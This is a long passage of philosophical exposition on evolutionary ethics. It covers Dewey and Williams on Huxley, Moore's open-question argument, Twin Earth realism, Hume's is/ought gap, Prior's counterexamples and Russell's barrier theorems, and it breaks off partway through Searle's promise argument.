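The American philosopher John Dewey, in *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), accepted that a garden needs constant work but denied that the gardener fights nature. Dewey argued that the gardener uses one part of nature to control another. The vegetables and the amount of water he gives them may be foreign to that plot, but both are ordinary enough in the world at large. Human intelligence connects a small environment to a larger one. Dewey called man an organ of the cosmic process, which has "come to consciousness" in him. Huxley's grandson Julian later made this idea the center of his own reply.

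Dewey described the struggle inside a person in a similar way. The impulses Huxley blamed on the "ape and tiger" are neither good nor bad in themselves. Courage, patience and even self-sacrifice draw on the same energy as aggression. People feel conflict because they have to adapt inherited impulses, which suited earlier conditions, to present ones. Animals faced a comparable problem when they moved from water to land. They still needed water, but in a different way, and it would have been odd to tell them that their future depended on combating it.

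Dewey also pointed out an apparent contradiction in Huxley's argument. The "Prolegomena" estimates that at most five percent of the population still struggle for bare existence, and concludes that the struggle no longer has much effect on civilized societies. Dewey asked why, in that case, morality must be devoted entirely to fighting it. Huxley could answer that the impulses outlast the competition that produced them, but that is very close to Dewey's own account. A man's taste for revenge, for example, does not disappear because his country has suppressed the blood feud.

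Dewey was less convincing when he tried to bring "fittest" and "best" back together. He agreed that organisms suited to a few of the conditions need not be the best. But he argued that human conditions now include society, with its habits, demands and ideals, and that whoever is fittest for the *whole* of the conditions is the best. He imagined a chief who persuades his tribe not to kill its sick and aged members by arguing that caring for them will teach the tribe foresight and loyalty, which will win its wars.

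The chief may be right about that. But even if the tribe would do better without its old people, most readers would still think it wicked to kill them, so their objection must rest on something other than fitness. Dewey's general claim has the same problem. In a police state, the people best adapted to society may be informers. Dewey could reply that a person must also fit the society's ideals and the changes still to come. But a police state has ideals too, and someone has to judge which ideals and changes deserve support. Once Dewey includes that judgment in the meaning of "fit", the fittest are the best by definition, and he can no longer learn anything about the best by finding out who is fit.

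### What the concession costs Huxley

Huxley's critics were right that he could not set morality against nature as a whole, but his arguments against evolutionary ethics did not depend on that opposition. Lichens would be the fittest organisms on a frozen Earth whether or not gardeners are part of nature. Knowing where a feeling came from does not justify it, whatever its origin. Conceding the critics' point strengthens his passage about the thief. If all human conduct belongs to the cosmic process, theft belongs to it as fully as charity does, so belonging to it cannot be what makes charity good.

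The concession undermines the advice to combat the cosmic process, at least as a general rule. A poisoner interferes with the course of nature as much as a doctor does, so resisting nature is no better a sign of goodness than following it. A narrower and more sensible recommendation remains, that societies should stop the strong from trampling the weak. Huxley's reason for it was that trampling is bad for people, and that reason doesn't depend on the cosmic process.

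### Williams's harsher version

Almost a century later, in a 1988 essay, the American evolutionary biologist George C. Williams argued that Huxley had judged nature too leniently. Williams allowed that "indifferent" might describe the physical universe, but he thought natural selection deserved a stronger word because it favors selfishness. Huxley had wavered on this, writing of the "moral indifference of nature" but also calling nature the headquarters of morality's enemy.

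Williams had a theory of selection that Huxley lacked. A gene spreads if it causes more copies of itself to reach later generations. It can do this by making an animal help its relatives, who are likely to carry the same gene, or help companions who will help it in return. Neither kind of help leads to sacrifices for strangers who can never repay them. Selection can also favor behavior that people find appalling. When a male langur monkey takes over a group, he may kill the infants that another male fathered, and their mothers then become fertile sooner and bear his own. Williams concluded that the human capacity for morality was an accidental by-product of a process that normally works against it.

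Williams's argument gives people a reason to distrust some of their evolved impulses, above all those toward rivals and strangers, but it is weaker as a verdict on evolution generally. Saying that selection "favors selfishness" means that genes for unrewarded sacrifice tend to become rarer, and we can infer little from this about the motives of the animals that carry the genes. A mother's love may have spread because it preserved copies of her genes, but she cares about her child. Williams's condemnation of infanticide also had to come from outside biology, as did Huxley's ideal of the general good. And the process that produced the langur's behavior also produced eyesight, wound healing and parents' affection for their young, which nobody has a moral reason to combat.

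## Moore's open-question argument against evolutionary ethics

Huxley, and later Williams, judged nature by moral standards they did not get from biology, but neither said much about what separates a moral standard from a biological fact. G. E. Moore took up that question in *Principia Ethica* (1903), ten years after Huxley's lecture. He argued that "good" names a property that no science studies. If he was right, biologists could learn everything about evolution without learning that any of its products is good.

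### "Good" as a simple property

In the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore asked how to define "good". He wanted an account of what goodness consists of, not a dictionary entry. A horse can be defined this way, by listing its head, heart, four legs and other parts and saying how they are arranged. Yellow can't, because it has no parts. Physicists can say which vibrations of light make people see yellow, but people saw yellow for thousands of years before anyone suspected the vibrations existed. Moore concluded that the vibrations correspond to yellow but are not what we mean by it. He thought "good" was simple in the same way, and therefore indefinable.

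People can say which things are good without defining "good", just as they can say that ripe lemons are yellow without defining "yellow". Moore named love and the appreciation of beauty as the chief goods.

It would be useful to know that all good things share some further property, such as being pleasant. But Moore thought that philosophers who believe they have found such a property tend to claim that goodness is nothing else, and he called this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. The name is slightly misleading, because in his second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, he also applies it to people who define "good" in terms of a reality beyond the senses. He also thought it didn't matter which natural property a philosopher chose. In his view, John Stuart Mill had replaced ethics with psychology, and the physicist John Tyndall, who advised people to "conform to the laws of matter", had replaced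 it with physics.

### The argument in steps

Moore considered three possibilities: "good" stands for something complex, it means nothing at all, or it stands for something simple. Shackel (2021) describes this as an argument by exhaustion, in which Moore tries to establish that "good" stands for something simple by eliminating the other two possibilities.

To argue that goodness is not complex, Moore tested a definition he found plausible, that to be good is to be what we desire to desire. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, traces this definition to a paper Bertrand Russell read to a secret Cambridge society in 1897. A lazy man may desire to desire exercise. Moore pointed out that we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire it. If the definition were right, we would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire exercise, and nobody who asks the first question has anything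 so complicated in mind. *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* extends the test to pleasure and any other candidate. Moore thought, for instance, that a person who asks whether pleasure is "after all good" can tell that she isn't asking whether pleasure is pleasant.

Pigden restates the argument with its assumptions in the open. Applied to "more evolved", it goes like this:

1. A competent speaker can know that something is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good.
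2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. So "good" does not mean "more evolved".
4. Words with different meanings stand for different properties.
5. So being good is not the same property as being more evolved.

Line 3 contradicts the meaning reading of the bridge premise, on which "good" just means "what evolution tends toward". Line 5 also contradicts the identity reading, but it depends on the extra assumption in line 4.

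Pigden distinguishes the open-question argument from an older one that Moore took from Sidgwick, which Pigden calls the Barren Tautology Argument. Russell summarized the older argument using evolution as the example. We ask an evolutionist why we should prefer one thing to another, and he replies that the more evolved is the better. But if "better" means "more evolved", he has told us only that the more evolved is the more evolved, which is no reason to do anything. Defining "better" this way protects his principle from doubt but makes it useless as advice. The argument works only against people who want their definition to recommend something, as evolutionary ethicists do. The logician Arthur Prior likewise holds, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, that Moore showed some naturalists to be inconsistent but did not disprove naturalism.

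Moore accepted that a principle can be true even if someone defends it with the naturalistic fallacy. His example was Jeremy Bentham, who held that the greatest happiness is the right end of action and seemed to support this by defining "right" as conducive to general happiness. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore grants that Bentham's principle "may be true all the same" and objects only to the reason. By the same standard, it may be true that whatever is more evolved is better. Moore still thought that defining "good" was harmful, because someone who believes the word's meaning settles the matter will stop looking at other possible goods and cut her opponents short.

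### Moore on health and on Spencer

Before he reached Spencer, Moore discussed health, which many people regard as a good defined by nature. A scientist might define it as the normal state of an organism, or as the state that evolution preserves. But Socrates and Shakespeare were far from normal, and nobody thinks less of them for it. Without denying that health is good, Moore argued that a medical definition could not show it, because "healthy" in ordinary speech already implies approval and "normal" does not. The word "higher" causes the same problem in discussions of evolution. Moore noted that Spencer constantly used "more evolved" as equivalent to "higher", although Darwin's theory does not rank organisms as higher or lower. People supposed, for instance, that the "higher races" had tended to outlive the North American Indians, on which Moore commented, "We can kill them more easily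 than they can kill us."

Moore defined evolutionistic ethics as the view that the course of evolution shows us the direction in which we ought to develop because it shows us where we are already heading. He admitted that Guyau was a clearer example of this view than Spencer, since Guyau openly took the expansion and intensity of life as the ideal and gave a naturalistic reason for doing so. But English readers knew Spencer better.

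In the first two chapters of *The Data of Ethics*, Spencer argues that peaceful, cooperative conduct is more evolved than warlike conduct. He then says that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. Moore objected that Spencer had argued at length for the first claim but not for the second, and showed no sign of noticing that the second needed its own argument. From this he inferred that the naturalistic fallacy had influenced Spencer. He would not say that Spencer believed "better" to mean "more evolved", because Spencer's third chapter makes everything depend on whether life is pleasant. Moore's verdict was therefore more guarded than its reputation suggests. He thought Spencer's main view was that pleasure is the only good and that the direction of evolution is the best guide to getting it, and he found no fallacy in using evolution as a guide.

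Moore did find a muddle in Spencer's argument. Spencer wrote as though more evolved conduct is better so long as it produces more life and life contains more pleasure than pain. But a person who values only pleasure cannot accept this. Suppose one life lasts eighty years, with one more unit of pleasure than pain each year, and another lasts forty years, with ten more units each year. The longer life meets both of Spencer's conditions, yet its total surplus is 80 units and the shorter life's is 400. If Spencer still preferred the longer life, he must have valued quantity of life for its own sake. Moore also suspected Spencer of committing the naturalistic fallacy by equating "good" with "pleasant" rather than with "more evolved", since Spencer had said that nobody could define virtue except in terms of happiness.

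Other philosophers of the period also concluded that Spencer was fundamentally a hedonist. According to Lillehammer, in *Ethics, evolution and the a priori*, W. D. Ross and Hastings Rashdall both held that Spencer's case for pleasure rested not on evolution but on the claim that we cannot coherently think of good and bad in any other way, which a person can check by reflection alone. Rashdall added that Spencer's real data came from a Somerset village in the 1830s. Lillehammer argues that historians have overstated the role of the naturalistic fallacy in explaining why British philosophers lost interest in evolution. Moore's contemporaries believed that people know the basic truths of morality by reflection, so no discovery in biology could overturn them.

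### Three permitted links and a condemned one

At the end of his discussion, in section 34 of *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore lists the ways evolution might bear on ethics and condemns only one of them.

A person can believe that evolution has in fact been progress without committing a fallacy, but the belief gives little guidance. Evolution gave our ancestors upright posture, which freed their hands but also caused back pain. Someone who thinks the change was an improvement on the whole still has to decide which of its effects were improvements. She cannot infer this from her overall judgment, because that judgment depends on how she evaluates the effects.

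It is also not a fallacy to treat being more evolved as a criterion of being better, in the sense of a reliable sign of it. Moore took this to be Spencer's main view. To establish the sign, however, one must first know what is better and then show that the two go together. Moore doubted that anyone who had done that would still need the sign. His doubt was a little hasty, because people calibrate an instrument on cases they can check so that they can use it on cases they can't, and a trend might serve in the same way. Spencer, however, had not done this calibration.

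Moore most readily accepted a practical link between evolution and ethics. Studying evolution can show what it is possible to attain and how. For example, a doctor who knows that bacteria evolve resistance will prescribe antibiotics differently, but she still prescribes them because she wants her patients to recover. Moore said that writers on evolution rarely confined the study of evolution to this "humble, ancillary" role.

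Moore condemned treating the direction of evolution as a sufficient reason for going that way. He thought this could rest only on a confused belief that "good" *means* the side on which nature is working. That claim is too strong, because by his own account of Bentham, a person can hold a principle without basing it on a definition, and Moore thought that the most basic principles about value have no proof. Someone could therefore assert as a basic principle that we ought to go where evolution goes, without committing a fallacy in Moore's sense. The principle would still be open to Huxley's objection that the impulses of the thief and the murderer evolved as surely as anyone else's.

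Moore made an exception for people with metaphysical beliefs, which he treated separately. If a benevolent God directs evolution, for instance, its direction might well be a good one to follow, but the reason to follow it would be that God is benevolent.

### A temporary episode

Moore then questioned whether evolution is a general tendency of nature. Darwin's principle of natural selection is a law, because it states what will always happen under given conditions. But the development of higher organisms from lower ones happened on Earth because conditions here were suitable. Under other conditions, the same laws would produce decline, then called "involution", or the extinction of humanity. Moore saw no reason to think that favorable conditions had always existed or always would. Popper later made the distinction between laws and trends central to his criticism of historical prophecy.

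Moore thought that evolutionary ethics drew its appeal from confusing a historical process with a law of nature. People admire the rise of living things from simple beginnings, and they respect laws of nature. If they mistake that rise for a law, they give it the authority of a law and come to see laws of nature in general as benevolent. Once they separate the two, they are left with a law that holds whether or not organisms improve and a historical rise that may not last.

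This objection does not depend on the meaning of "good". Even someone who knew that whatever nature favors is good would still need evidence that nature favors intelligence or cooperation over lichens.

### Frankena's charge of begging the question

William Frankena published the best-known early criticism of Moore in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), which appeared in *Mind*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), the objection is that Moore begs the question by assuming that a sentence such as "pleasure is good" is not true by definition, which his opponent denies. Someone who thinks that "good" means "more evolved" will say that the question whether more evolved things are good is closed, and that Moore is wrong to think it open.

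Moore answered that sentences such as "more evolved animals are better" do not look like tautologies. "More evolved animals are more evolved" is uninformative, whereas "more evolved animals are better" looks like a claim that someone might deny. Pigden also rejects Frankena's charge that the argument begs the question. Its first premise concerns what speakers find intelligible, which people can check without first deciding whether naturalism is true. The way evolutionary ethicists argue also supports Moore. They present extensive evidence that more evolved conduct is better, which would be unnecessary if the claim were a tautology like "bachelors are unmarried".

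Critics also object that each use of the test rules out only one definition, so one that nobody has thought of might survive. This is a serious problem for Moore's general conclusion that "good" is indefinable, but it hardly matters for evolutionary ethics, where the disputed definition has already been stated.

### Definitions that are true but not obvious

Line 2 of the argument, which says that speakers can always recognize sameness of meaning, has fared worse. In 1942 C. H. Langford drew attention to the paradox of analysis. If a definition gives the exact meaning of a word, then by line 2 everyone who knows the word can already see that the definition is correct, and they learn nothing from it. If they do learn something from it, then by line 2 it is wrong. Every definition would be either uninformative or false, which would have been a problem for Moore, who spent much of his career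 analyzing concepts.

Line 2 seems to be at fault. Children can pick out circles years before they learn that a circle is the set of points in a plane at the same distance from a center. A child might sincerely wonder whether every circle fits that definition, even though the definition is correct. "Good" might likewise have a correct definition that most speakers would at first reject.

Moore's defenders reply that reflection closes the question about circles. Once the child understands the geometry, she can no longer imagine a circle that fails the definition. The encyclopedia cites Ross for the view that no amount of reflection closes the question of whether pleasure is good. A person may become convinced that only pleasure is good and still see how someone could dispute it.

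Pigden gives a more modest version of the argument that avoids the paradox. If some competent speakers can conceive of a thing that is X but not good, this is evidence, though not proof, that "good" does not mean "X". Each definition needs its own evidence, which is stronger for some definitions than for others. Pigden tests this version on the theory of the philosopher David Lewis, who revived Russell's idea in 1989 and held that to be valuable is to be what we are ideally disposed to desire to desire. To find a counterexample, Pigden has to imagine that the extinction of humanity would be good, although even ideal human beings would not want it.

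Moore's open-question argument is easy to apply to "more evolved". Huxley had already described a cold planet on which lichens are the fittest survivors, and readers can easily think that such a planet would be worse than ours. Spencer provides even stronger evidence, because he greatly admired evolution and could still ask whether it had been a mistake.

### Water, H2O and Moral Twin Earth

The other weak point is line 4, which infers that two properties are different because the words for them differ in meaning. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, yet water is H2O. The philosopher Bob Durrant pointed out in 1970 that Moore needs line 4 and that it depends on a doubtful theory that a word means only the property it stands for. Without line 4, the argument stops at line 3, and goodness could still be identical with some natural property.

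The Cornell realists, a group of philosophers that includes Richard Boyd, built a theory of ethics on this possibility. On their view, moral words work somewhat as "water" does. "Water" refers to H2O because H2O is the stuff that has caused people to use the word as they do, whatever they believed about it. "Good" refers to whatever natural property similarly causes us to use "good" as we do, and we have to investigate to find out which property that is. Geirsson observes in *Moral Twin Earth* that this would give realists a fairly straightforward answer to Moore. An open question would only show that we have more to find out.

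Some philosophers deny that goodness is enough like water for this to work. Derek Parfit argued that the concept of water has a gap for science to fill. To be water is to have whatever property explains the behavior of the liquid in lakes and rivers, and chemists discovered what that property is. He thought the concept of goodness has no such gap, because being good is not a matter of having whatever other property plays a certain role.

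Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made the most widely discussed reply. In *Troubles for new wave moral semantics* (1992), they used a moral version of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story to revive the open-question argument. In Putnam's story, the lakes on Twin Earth hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say that "water" is not H2O, they do not contradict us, because they are talking about another substance. Now suppose our use of "right" ultimately responds to which actions have the best consequences, while on Moral Twin Earth it responds to some other property, such as obedience to Kantian rules. We say that it is right to break a promise to save a life, and they say that it isn't. If Boyd's theory were correct, each side would be speaking truly about its own property and there would be no dispute. But the two sides do seem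 to disagree. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) argues that they are giving different answers to the same question, whereas the two populations in the water case are talking about different things.

The argument rests on an intuition about an imaginary case, and not everyone trusts that intuition. In *Moore on Twin Earth*, Levy argues that the argument fails against Boyd. Jorn Sonderholm tried to show that the intuition is unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Elliott and Isserow hold that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for naturalists who think that moral words have naturalistic definitions. Philosophers have not reached agreement, so it remains possible that goodness is identical to some natural property.

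It does not follow that the property could be evolutionary success. Boyd's method requires us to look at what leads people to call things good, such as kindness, health and relief from pain. Natural selection has favored mosquitoes that can survive insecticide, but hardly anyone calls them good for that reason. A defender could answer that evolution favored kindness in our ancestors, and that "good" refers to kindness and similar traits. But then kindness would remain good even if selection began to work against it, so being favored by evolution would not be part of what makes it good. The defender would have explained how we came to value kindness, but would no longer be defending evolutionary ethics.

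The Twin Earth story is also a problem for her view. Imagine intelligent creatures descended from something like Williams's langurs, among whom selection has favored killing a rival's infants, and who call this good. A visitor from Earth calls it bad. If "good" on each planet refers to whatever evolution favored there, the visitor and her hosts are both right and have no real disagreement, though most people would think they have a serious one.

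### Why the question stays open

By 1992 two premises of Moore's original argument had been discredited, but many philosophers still felt that he had noticed something important. In *Toward fin de siecle ethics*, Darwall, Gibbard and Railton (1992) tried to say what it was, while accepting that he had relied on doubtful assumptions about how transparent our concepts are. In their restatement, the question stays open because calling something good is connected with guiding action. Asking whether a thing is really good is partly asking whether we ought to pursue it. For any natural property, we seem able to imagine clear-headed people who know that a thing has the property but don't see that fact as a reason to act.

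Frankena was moving toward this explanation fifty years earlier. Darwall, in *Normativity in Contemporary (and the History of) Ethics* (2025), quotes him as writing in 1942 that ethical judgments seem irreducible because they seem to say of some agent "that he ought to do something". Darwall agrees and concludes that an ethical question always concerns what attitude or action someone should take toward something. A complete description of that thing does not answer the question. A biologist can tell a farmer everything about how a strain of wheat rust evolved, and the farmer will still have to decide whether to spray it.

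Moore did not explain the open question in this way. He thought it possible, though rare, to judge something good without being moved toward it. The newer explanation most helped philosophers who believe that moral judgments express attitudes rather than state facts, because it fits their view that calling a thing good involves favoring it. But someone can accept the explanation and still believe that there are facts about what we have reason to do, beyond the facts of natural science.

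A naturalist may reply to the restatement that clear-headed people who are unmoved by goodness have something wrong with them, and that their indifference is no evidence of what goodness is. Or the naturalist may choose a natural property that is already connected with motivation. Lewis's definition has this advantage, because someone who desires to desire a thing has at least the beginnings of a motive to seek it. "More evolved" lacks it, because a person can learn that one arrangement is more evolved than another, which is a fact about its history or complexity, without any inclination to bring more of it about. The evolutionary definition is therefore among the easiest targets for the restated argument, as it was for the original.

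Moore's own theory of duty failed the open-question test. In *Principia Ethica* he defined what we ought to do as what will produce the most good. Russell pointed out in 1904 that this definition makes "we ought to do what produces the most good" as empty as the definitions Moore had attacked, and Moore abandoned it. So even someone who proved that the more evolved is better would still have to argue that we ought to promote it.

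### What a defender would have to show

A person who still wants to say that good is what evolution favors must first say what evolution favors without using evaluative words like "higher". Reproductive success meets this requirement, but mosquitoes and lichens have it too, so she would have to call their success good. If she chooses complexity or cooperation instead, she needs evidence that selection tends toward them in general, not just in the lineages she admires.

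If she means her claim as a definition, she has to explain why so many competent speakers, Spencer included, can doubt it without seeming confused, and why their doubts should disappear on reflection, as a child's doubts about circles do. If she means it as a discovery like the composition of water, she has to show that evolutionary success accounts for our use of "good" better than rivals such as pleasure and Copp's social cooperation, and explain why the visitor and the langurs' descendants seem to disagree. In either case, she has to explain why the fact that evolution favors something should give anybody a reason to want it.

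A defender of evolutionary ethics can avoid Moore's argument by treating the claim that evolutionary success is good as a basic moral principle, rather than as a definition of "good" or a discovery about what goodness is. But she must then either value an insecticide-resistant mosquito for its success or explain why that success doesn't count. It is hard to see how she could explain this without appealing to some good that the mosquito lacks and that isn't defined in evolutionary terms.

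## Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", and the misuse of the fallacy label

In Book III of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained about moralists who never state their moral premises. Someone who asserts as a basic moral principle that evolutionary success is good has at least stated hers. Hume's complaint predates Moore's by more than 150 years and concerns a different mistake, but many writers now call both mistakes "the naturalistic fallacy".

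### Hume's observation

Hume said that every moral system he had met began in the ordinary way, by proving that God exists or by describing human affairs. Then, "instead of the usual copulations of propositions, *is*, and *is not*", he suddenly found that every sentence contained an "ought" or an "ought not". He thought the change was easy to miss and very important. Since "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he thought writers should explain it and give a reason for what seemed to him "altogether inconceivable", that a statement with "ought" in it could be deduced from statements without one.

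Hume asked for an explanation and clearly doubted that anyone could give it. Later philosophers turned his doubt into a principle, often called Hume's law, that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be. Pigden (1989) suggests in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* that Hume was probably thinking of syllogisms, the main form of argument in the logic books of his time. A valid syllogism cannot have a term in its conclusion that is missing from its premises, so a syllogism with "ought" only in its conclusion is invalid.

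The observation comes at the end of a longer argument that people do not discover right and wrong by reasoning alone. In one of Hume's examples, an oak drops a seed, and the sapling grows taller than its parent and kills it. Hume thought that the sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderous child does to a parent, since each destroys what produced it. But nobody thinks the sapling wicked, so he concluded that the wickedness of killing a parent cannot consist in that relation. Most readers will object that the child, unlike the sapling, *chose* to kill. Hume's reply, that the choice only causes the act and does not alter the relation, is not very convincing. He also claimed that if we examine a murder, we find only motives, thoughts and actions, and that we find the vice only when we notice our own disapproval.

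A person can reject all of this and still accept what Hume said about "ought". Pigden points out that Ralph Cudworth, who believed that reason discovers moral truths, made much the same point before Hume did. Thomas Reid, who held that moral judgments describe facts, readily agreed with it.

### Hume and Moore compared

Hume objected to a kind of inference, and Moore to a kind of definition.

| | Hume's gap | Moore's naturalistic fallacy |
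|---|---|---|
| What it rules out | Inferring an "ought" from premises that only say what is | Defining "good" as some other property |
| Does it allow moral facts? | Yes, though Hume himself traced morality to feeling | Yes; Moore thought goodness was a real property |
| Does it apply to "God commands it"? | Yes, if someone concludes from the command alone that we ought to obey | Yes, if someone says that "good" means "commanded by God" |

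Suppose a believer argues that charity is good because God commands it. Hume's point applies, because she has left out a premise linking God's command to goodness. (He wrote about "ought", but the same gap separates the command from "good".) Moore's objection does not apply, because she has not defined anything. If she adds that "good" means "commanded by God", she supplies the missing premise and answers Hume, but with a definition of the sort Moore rejected. If she instead adds the moral principle that whatever God commands is good, neither objection applies, and her critics must argue against the principle itself.

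Pigden distinguishes three claims that are often confused in this debate: that moral conclusions do not follow from nonmoral premises, that moral words do not mean the same as nonmoral ones, and that moral properties are not natural properties. Only the third contradicts naturalism, the view that goodness is part of the natural world. Hume's gap, the first claim, therefore does not refute the identity reading of the bridge premise. Goodness might still be the same property as lying in the direction of history, but we would need that identity as a premise to deduce anything about goodness from the direction of history.

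### The appeal to nature

The appeal to nature is a cruder error than either of these. It is the argument that something is good because it is natural, or bad because it is unnatural. Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, gives the example of arguing that promiscuity is more acceptable in men because men are naturally more promiscuous than women. Advertisers rely on the same idea when they call a herbal remedy natural, but natural substances such as hemlock can be poisonous.

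A few pages after his remark about "ought", Hume argued that the natural does not coincide with the good in any of three senses of "natural". He thought no word was more ambiguous than "nature". If "natural" means "not miraculous", then vice is as natural as virtue, because both occur without miracles. If it means "common", then heroic virtue is as unnatural as extreme brutality, because both are rare. If it means "not artificial", then neither virtuous nor vicious actions are natural, because people perform both by design.

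The appeal to nature usually concerns how things already are, whereas a trend-to-value argument concerns where they are going, so the two can support opposite policies. For example, someone who admires whatever is natural may want to preserve a forest that someone who admires the growth of cities may want to build on.

### How one label came to cover so much

Curry found at least eight different mistakes that writers have called the naturalistic fallacy. Daniel Dennett used the name for deriving "ought" from "is", and so did Teehan and diCarlo (2004) in *On the Naturalistic Fallacy*. Robert Wright used it for drawing values from evolution or any other part of nature, Dylan Evans for arguing that something is good because it is natural, and David Buss for the belief that whatever exists should exist. William Rottschaefer used it for confusing the cause of a belief with a reason for holding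 it. Of the writers Curry quotes, Pigden and Simon Blackburn stay closest to Moore.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that any other widely used phrase in philosophy was "such a spectacular misnomer" as "naturalistic fallacy". A fallacy is a mistake in inference, but the people Moore accused had at worst given a wrong definition. Williams thought "naturalistic" was worse, because it spoiled a useful word that had described ethics explaining morality in worldly terms, without God. Aristotle's ethics was naturalistic in this sense, but Williams denied that Aristotle had committed Moore's fallacy. Some of the most obvious offenders defined goodness by the will of God, so they were not naturalists at all.

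Williams also explained how the label spread from Moore's target to Hume's. Moore's ban covered theological definitions as well as naturalistic ones, but it did not cover definitions of every moral word, since Moore himself defined "right" in terms of "good". Philosophers came to understand it as a ban on defining evaluative words wholly in nonevaluative terms. A definition is a two-way implication. If "good" meant "more evolved", then "this is more evolved" would imply "this is good", and vice versa. It was a short step from banning such definitions to banning every one-way implication from nonevaluative premises to an evaluative conclusion, and that wider ban includes Hume's.

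Curry recommends asking "Which one?" when anyone speaks of the naturalistic fallacy. This is good advice, though Curry is unreliable about Moore. He claims that Moore, like Hume, thought goodness existed only in the mind, citing Moore's habit of calling good an "object of thought". But Moore meant that goodness is something we can think about, and he believed that things have it whether or not anybody notices.

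Curry wanted to defend his own theory against the charge of committing the naturalistic fallacy. He holds that moral values come from evolved desires that lead people to cooperate. On his view a desire is moral if it promotes the common good, so he does not have to say that every evolved desire is good or that evolution has a direction. He is right that calling this a "naturalistic fallacy" does not refute it. He is less persuasive when he compares goodness with sweetness. He argues that if sugar tastes sweet to us because our ancestors needed energy, it makes no sense to ask whether it is *really* sweet, and it makes no more sense to ask whether what our moral feelings approve of is really good. But people do ask that about their moral feelings, and sometimes decide that a feeling of disgust or loyalty has misled them, while they do not reconsider in this way whether honey is sweet.

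### Prior's tea-drinkers

Hume's principle itself turned out to need repair. Arthur Prior defended it in a book in 1949, but in a 1960 article, "The Autonomy of Ethics", he attacked it with counterexamples. Pigden gives a simplified version of the best-known one:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The argument is valid, because "A" entails "A or B" whatever B may be. Its premise is an ordinary fact, and its conclusion contains an "ought". The obvious reply is that an either-or sentence like this is not really a moral claim. But then Prior, who was a New Zealander himself, could use the sentence as a premise:

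1. Tea-drinking is *not* common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
3. So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This argument is valid too, and its conclusion is certainly moral. If the either-or sentence is moral, a moral conclusion follows from the fact that tea-drinking is common. If it is not, a moral conclusion follows from two nonmoral premises. Either way, Hume's law seems to be false.

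Pigden replied by swapping the moral words for non-moral ones. If tea-drinking is common in England, it also follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander is a hedgehog. This doesn't show that we can learn about hedgehogs by studying tea, because the conclusion would follow whatever came after "or". Pigden therefore restated Hume's law to say that if a moral word appears only in the conclusion of a valid argument, we can replace it with any other word of the same grammatical type and the argument will still be valid.

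The same trick works outside ethics. *Barriers to Consequence* (Restall and Russell, 2010) compares Hume's law with other principles of the same form, such as the principle that no statement about the future follows from statements about the past. From "it rained yesterday" we can validly infer "either it rained yesterday or the sea will boil tomorrow". Hardly anyone would conclude from this that yesterday's weather entails tomorrow's, so Restall and Russell looked for a way to state all these principles that such examples could not refute.

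Gillian Russell (2023) developed an improved version in *Barriers to Entailment*, which Pigden (2025) explains in a review of the book. Logicians who study "ought" often imagine a set of possible worlds, some of which count as ideal, and treat "it ought to be that A" as true if A holds in all the ideal worlds. If we keep the ordinary facts fixed and change only which worlds count as ideal, the truth of "Tea-drinking is common in England" is unaffected, but "Every New Zealander ought to be shot" can go from true to false, because a world in which some New Zealanders are alive and well may now count as ideal. On Russell's account, premises are descriptive if no such change affects their truth, and a conclusion is normative if some such change can affect its truth. She proves that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless the truth of the premises guarantees that the conclusion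 stays true however we change the ideals.

Suppose some true descriptive premises entail a conclusion. Because the premises are descriptive, they stay true however we change the ideals, so the conclusion they entail stays true too.

If tea-drinking is common in England, then "either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot" stays true whatever the ideals are, so it falls under Russell's exception. The argument that every New Zealander ought to be shot is not a counterexample either, because its premises taken together are not descriptive. If tea-drinking is not common, the either-or sentence is true only if every New Zealander ought to be shot, so a change of ideals can make it false.

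The exception is harmless, because a conclusion that holds under every set of ideals cannot recommend one of them over another. A mayor who learns that either cities are growing or we ought to build more of them has learned nothing about what to build. In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, Vranas (2010) pointed out, as an objection to the 2010 version, that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", since whatever holds in all possible worlds holds in all the ideal ones. A similar reply works, because although it is obligatory in this technical sense that two and two make four, this does not require anyone to do anything.

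Pigden warns against drawing too much from these proofs. No statement about tomorrow follows logically from statements about yesterday, but nobody infers that statements about tomorrow are neither true nor false. The comparison suggests that many twentieth-century philosophers were wrong to conclude from Hume's gap that moral judgments are something like commands rather than statements of fact. Even if the moral facts depend entirely on the nonmoral ones, so that two acts alike in every other way could not differ in rightness, that dependence would not make moral conclusions follow logically from nonmoral premises.

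The comparison also shows how little Hume's law rules out. We cannot deduce from the sun's past behavior that it will rise tomorrow, but that behavior is excellent evidence that it will. Similarly, a fact may be evidence that something is good without entailing that it is. Hume's gap therefore doesn't rule out reading the bridge premise as a claim about evidence.

### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle tried to derive an "ought" that tells somebody to do something. His 1964 article "How to Derive 'Ought' from 'Is'" starts from a fact about what a man named Jones said:

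1. Jones said, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. So Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. So Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

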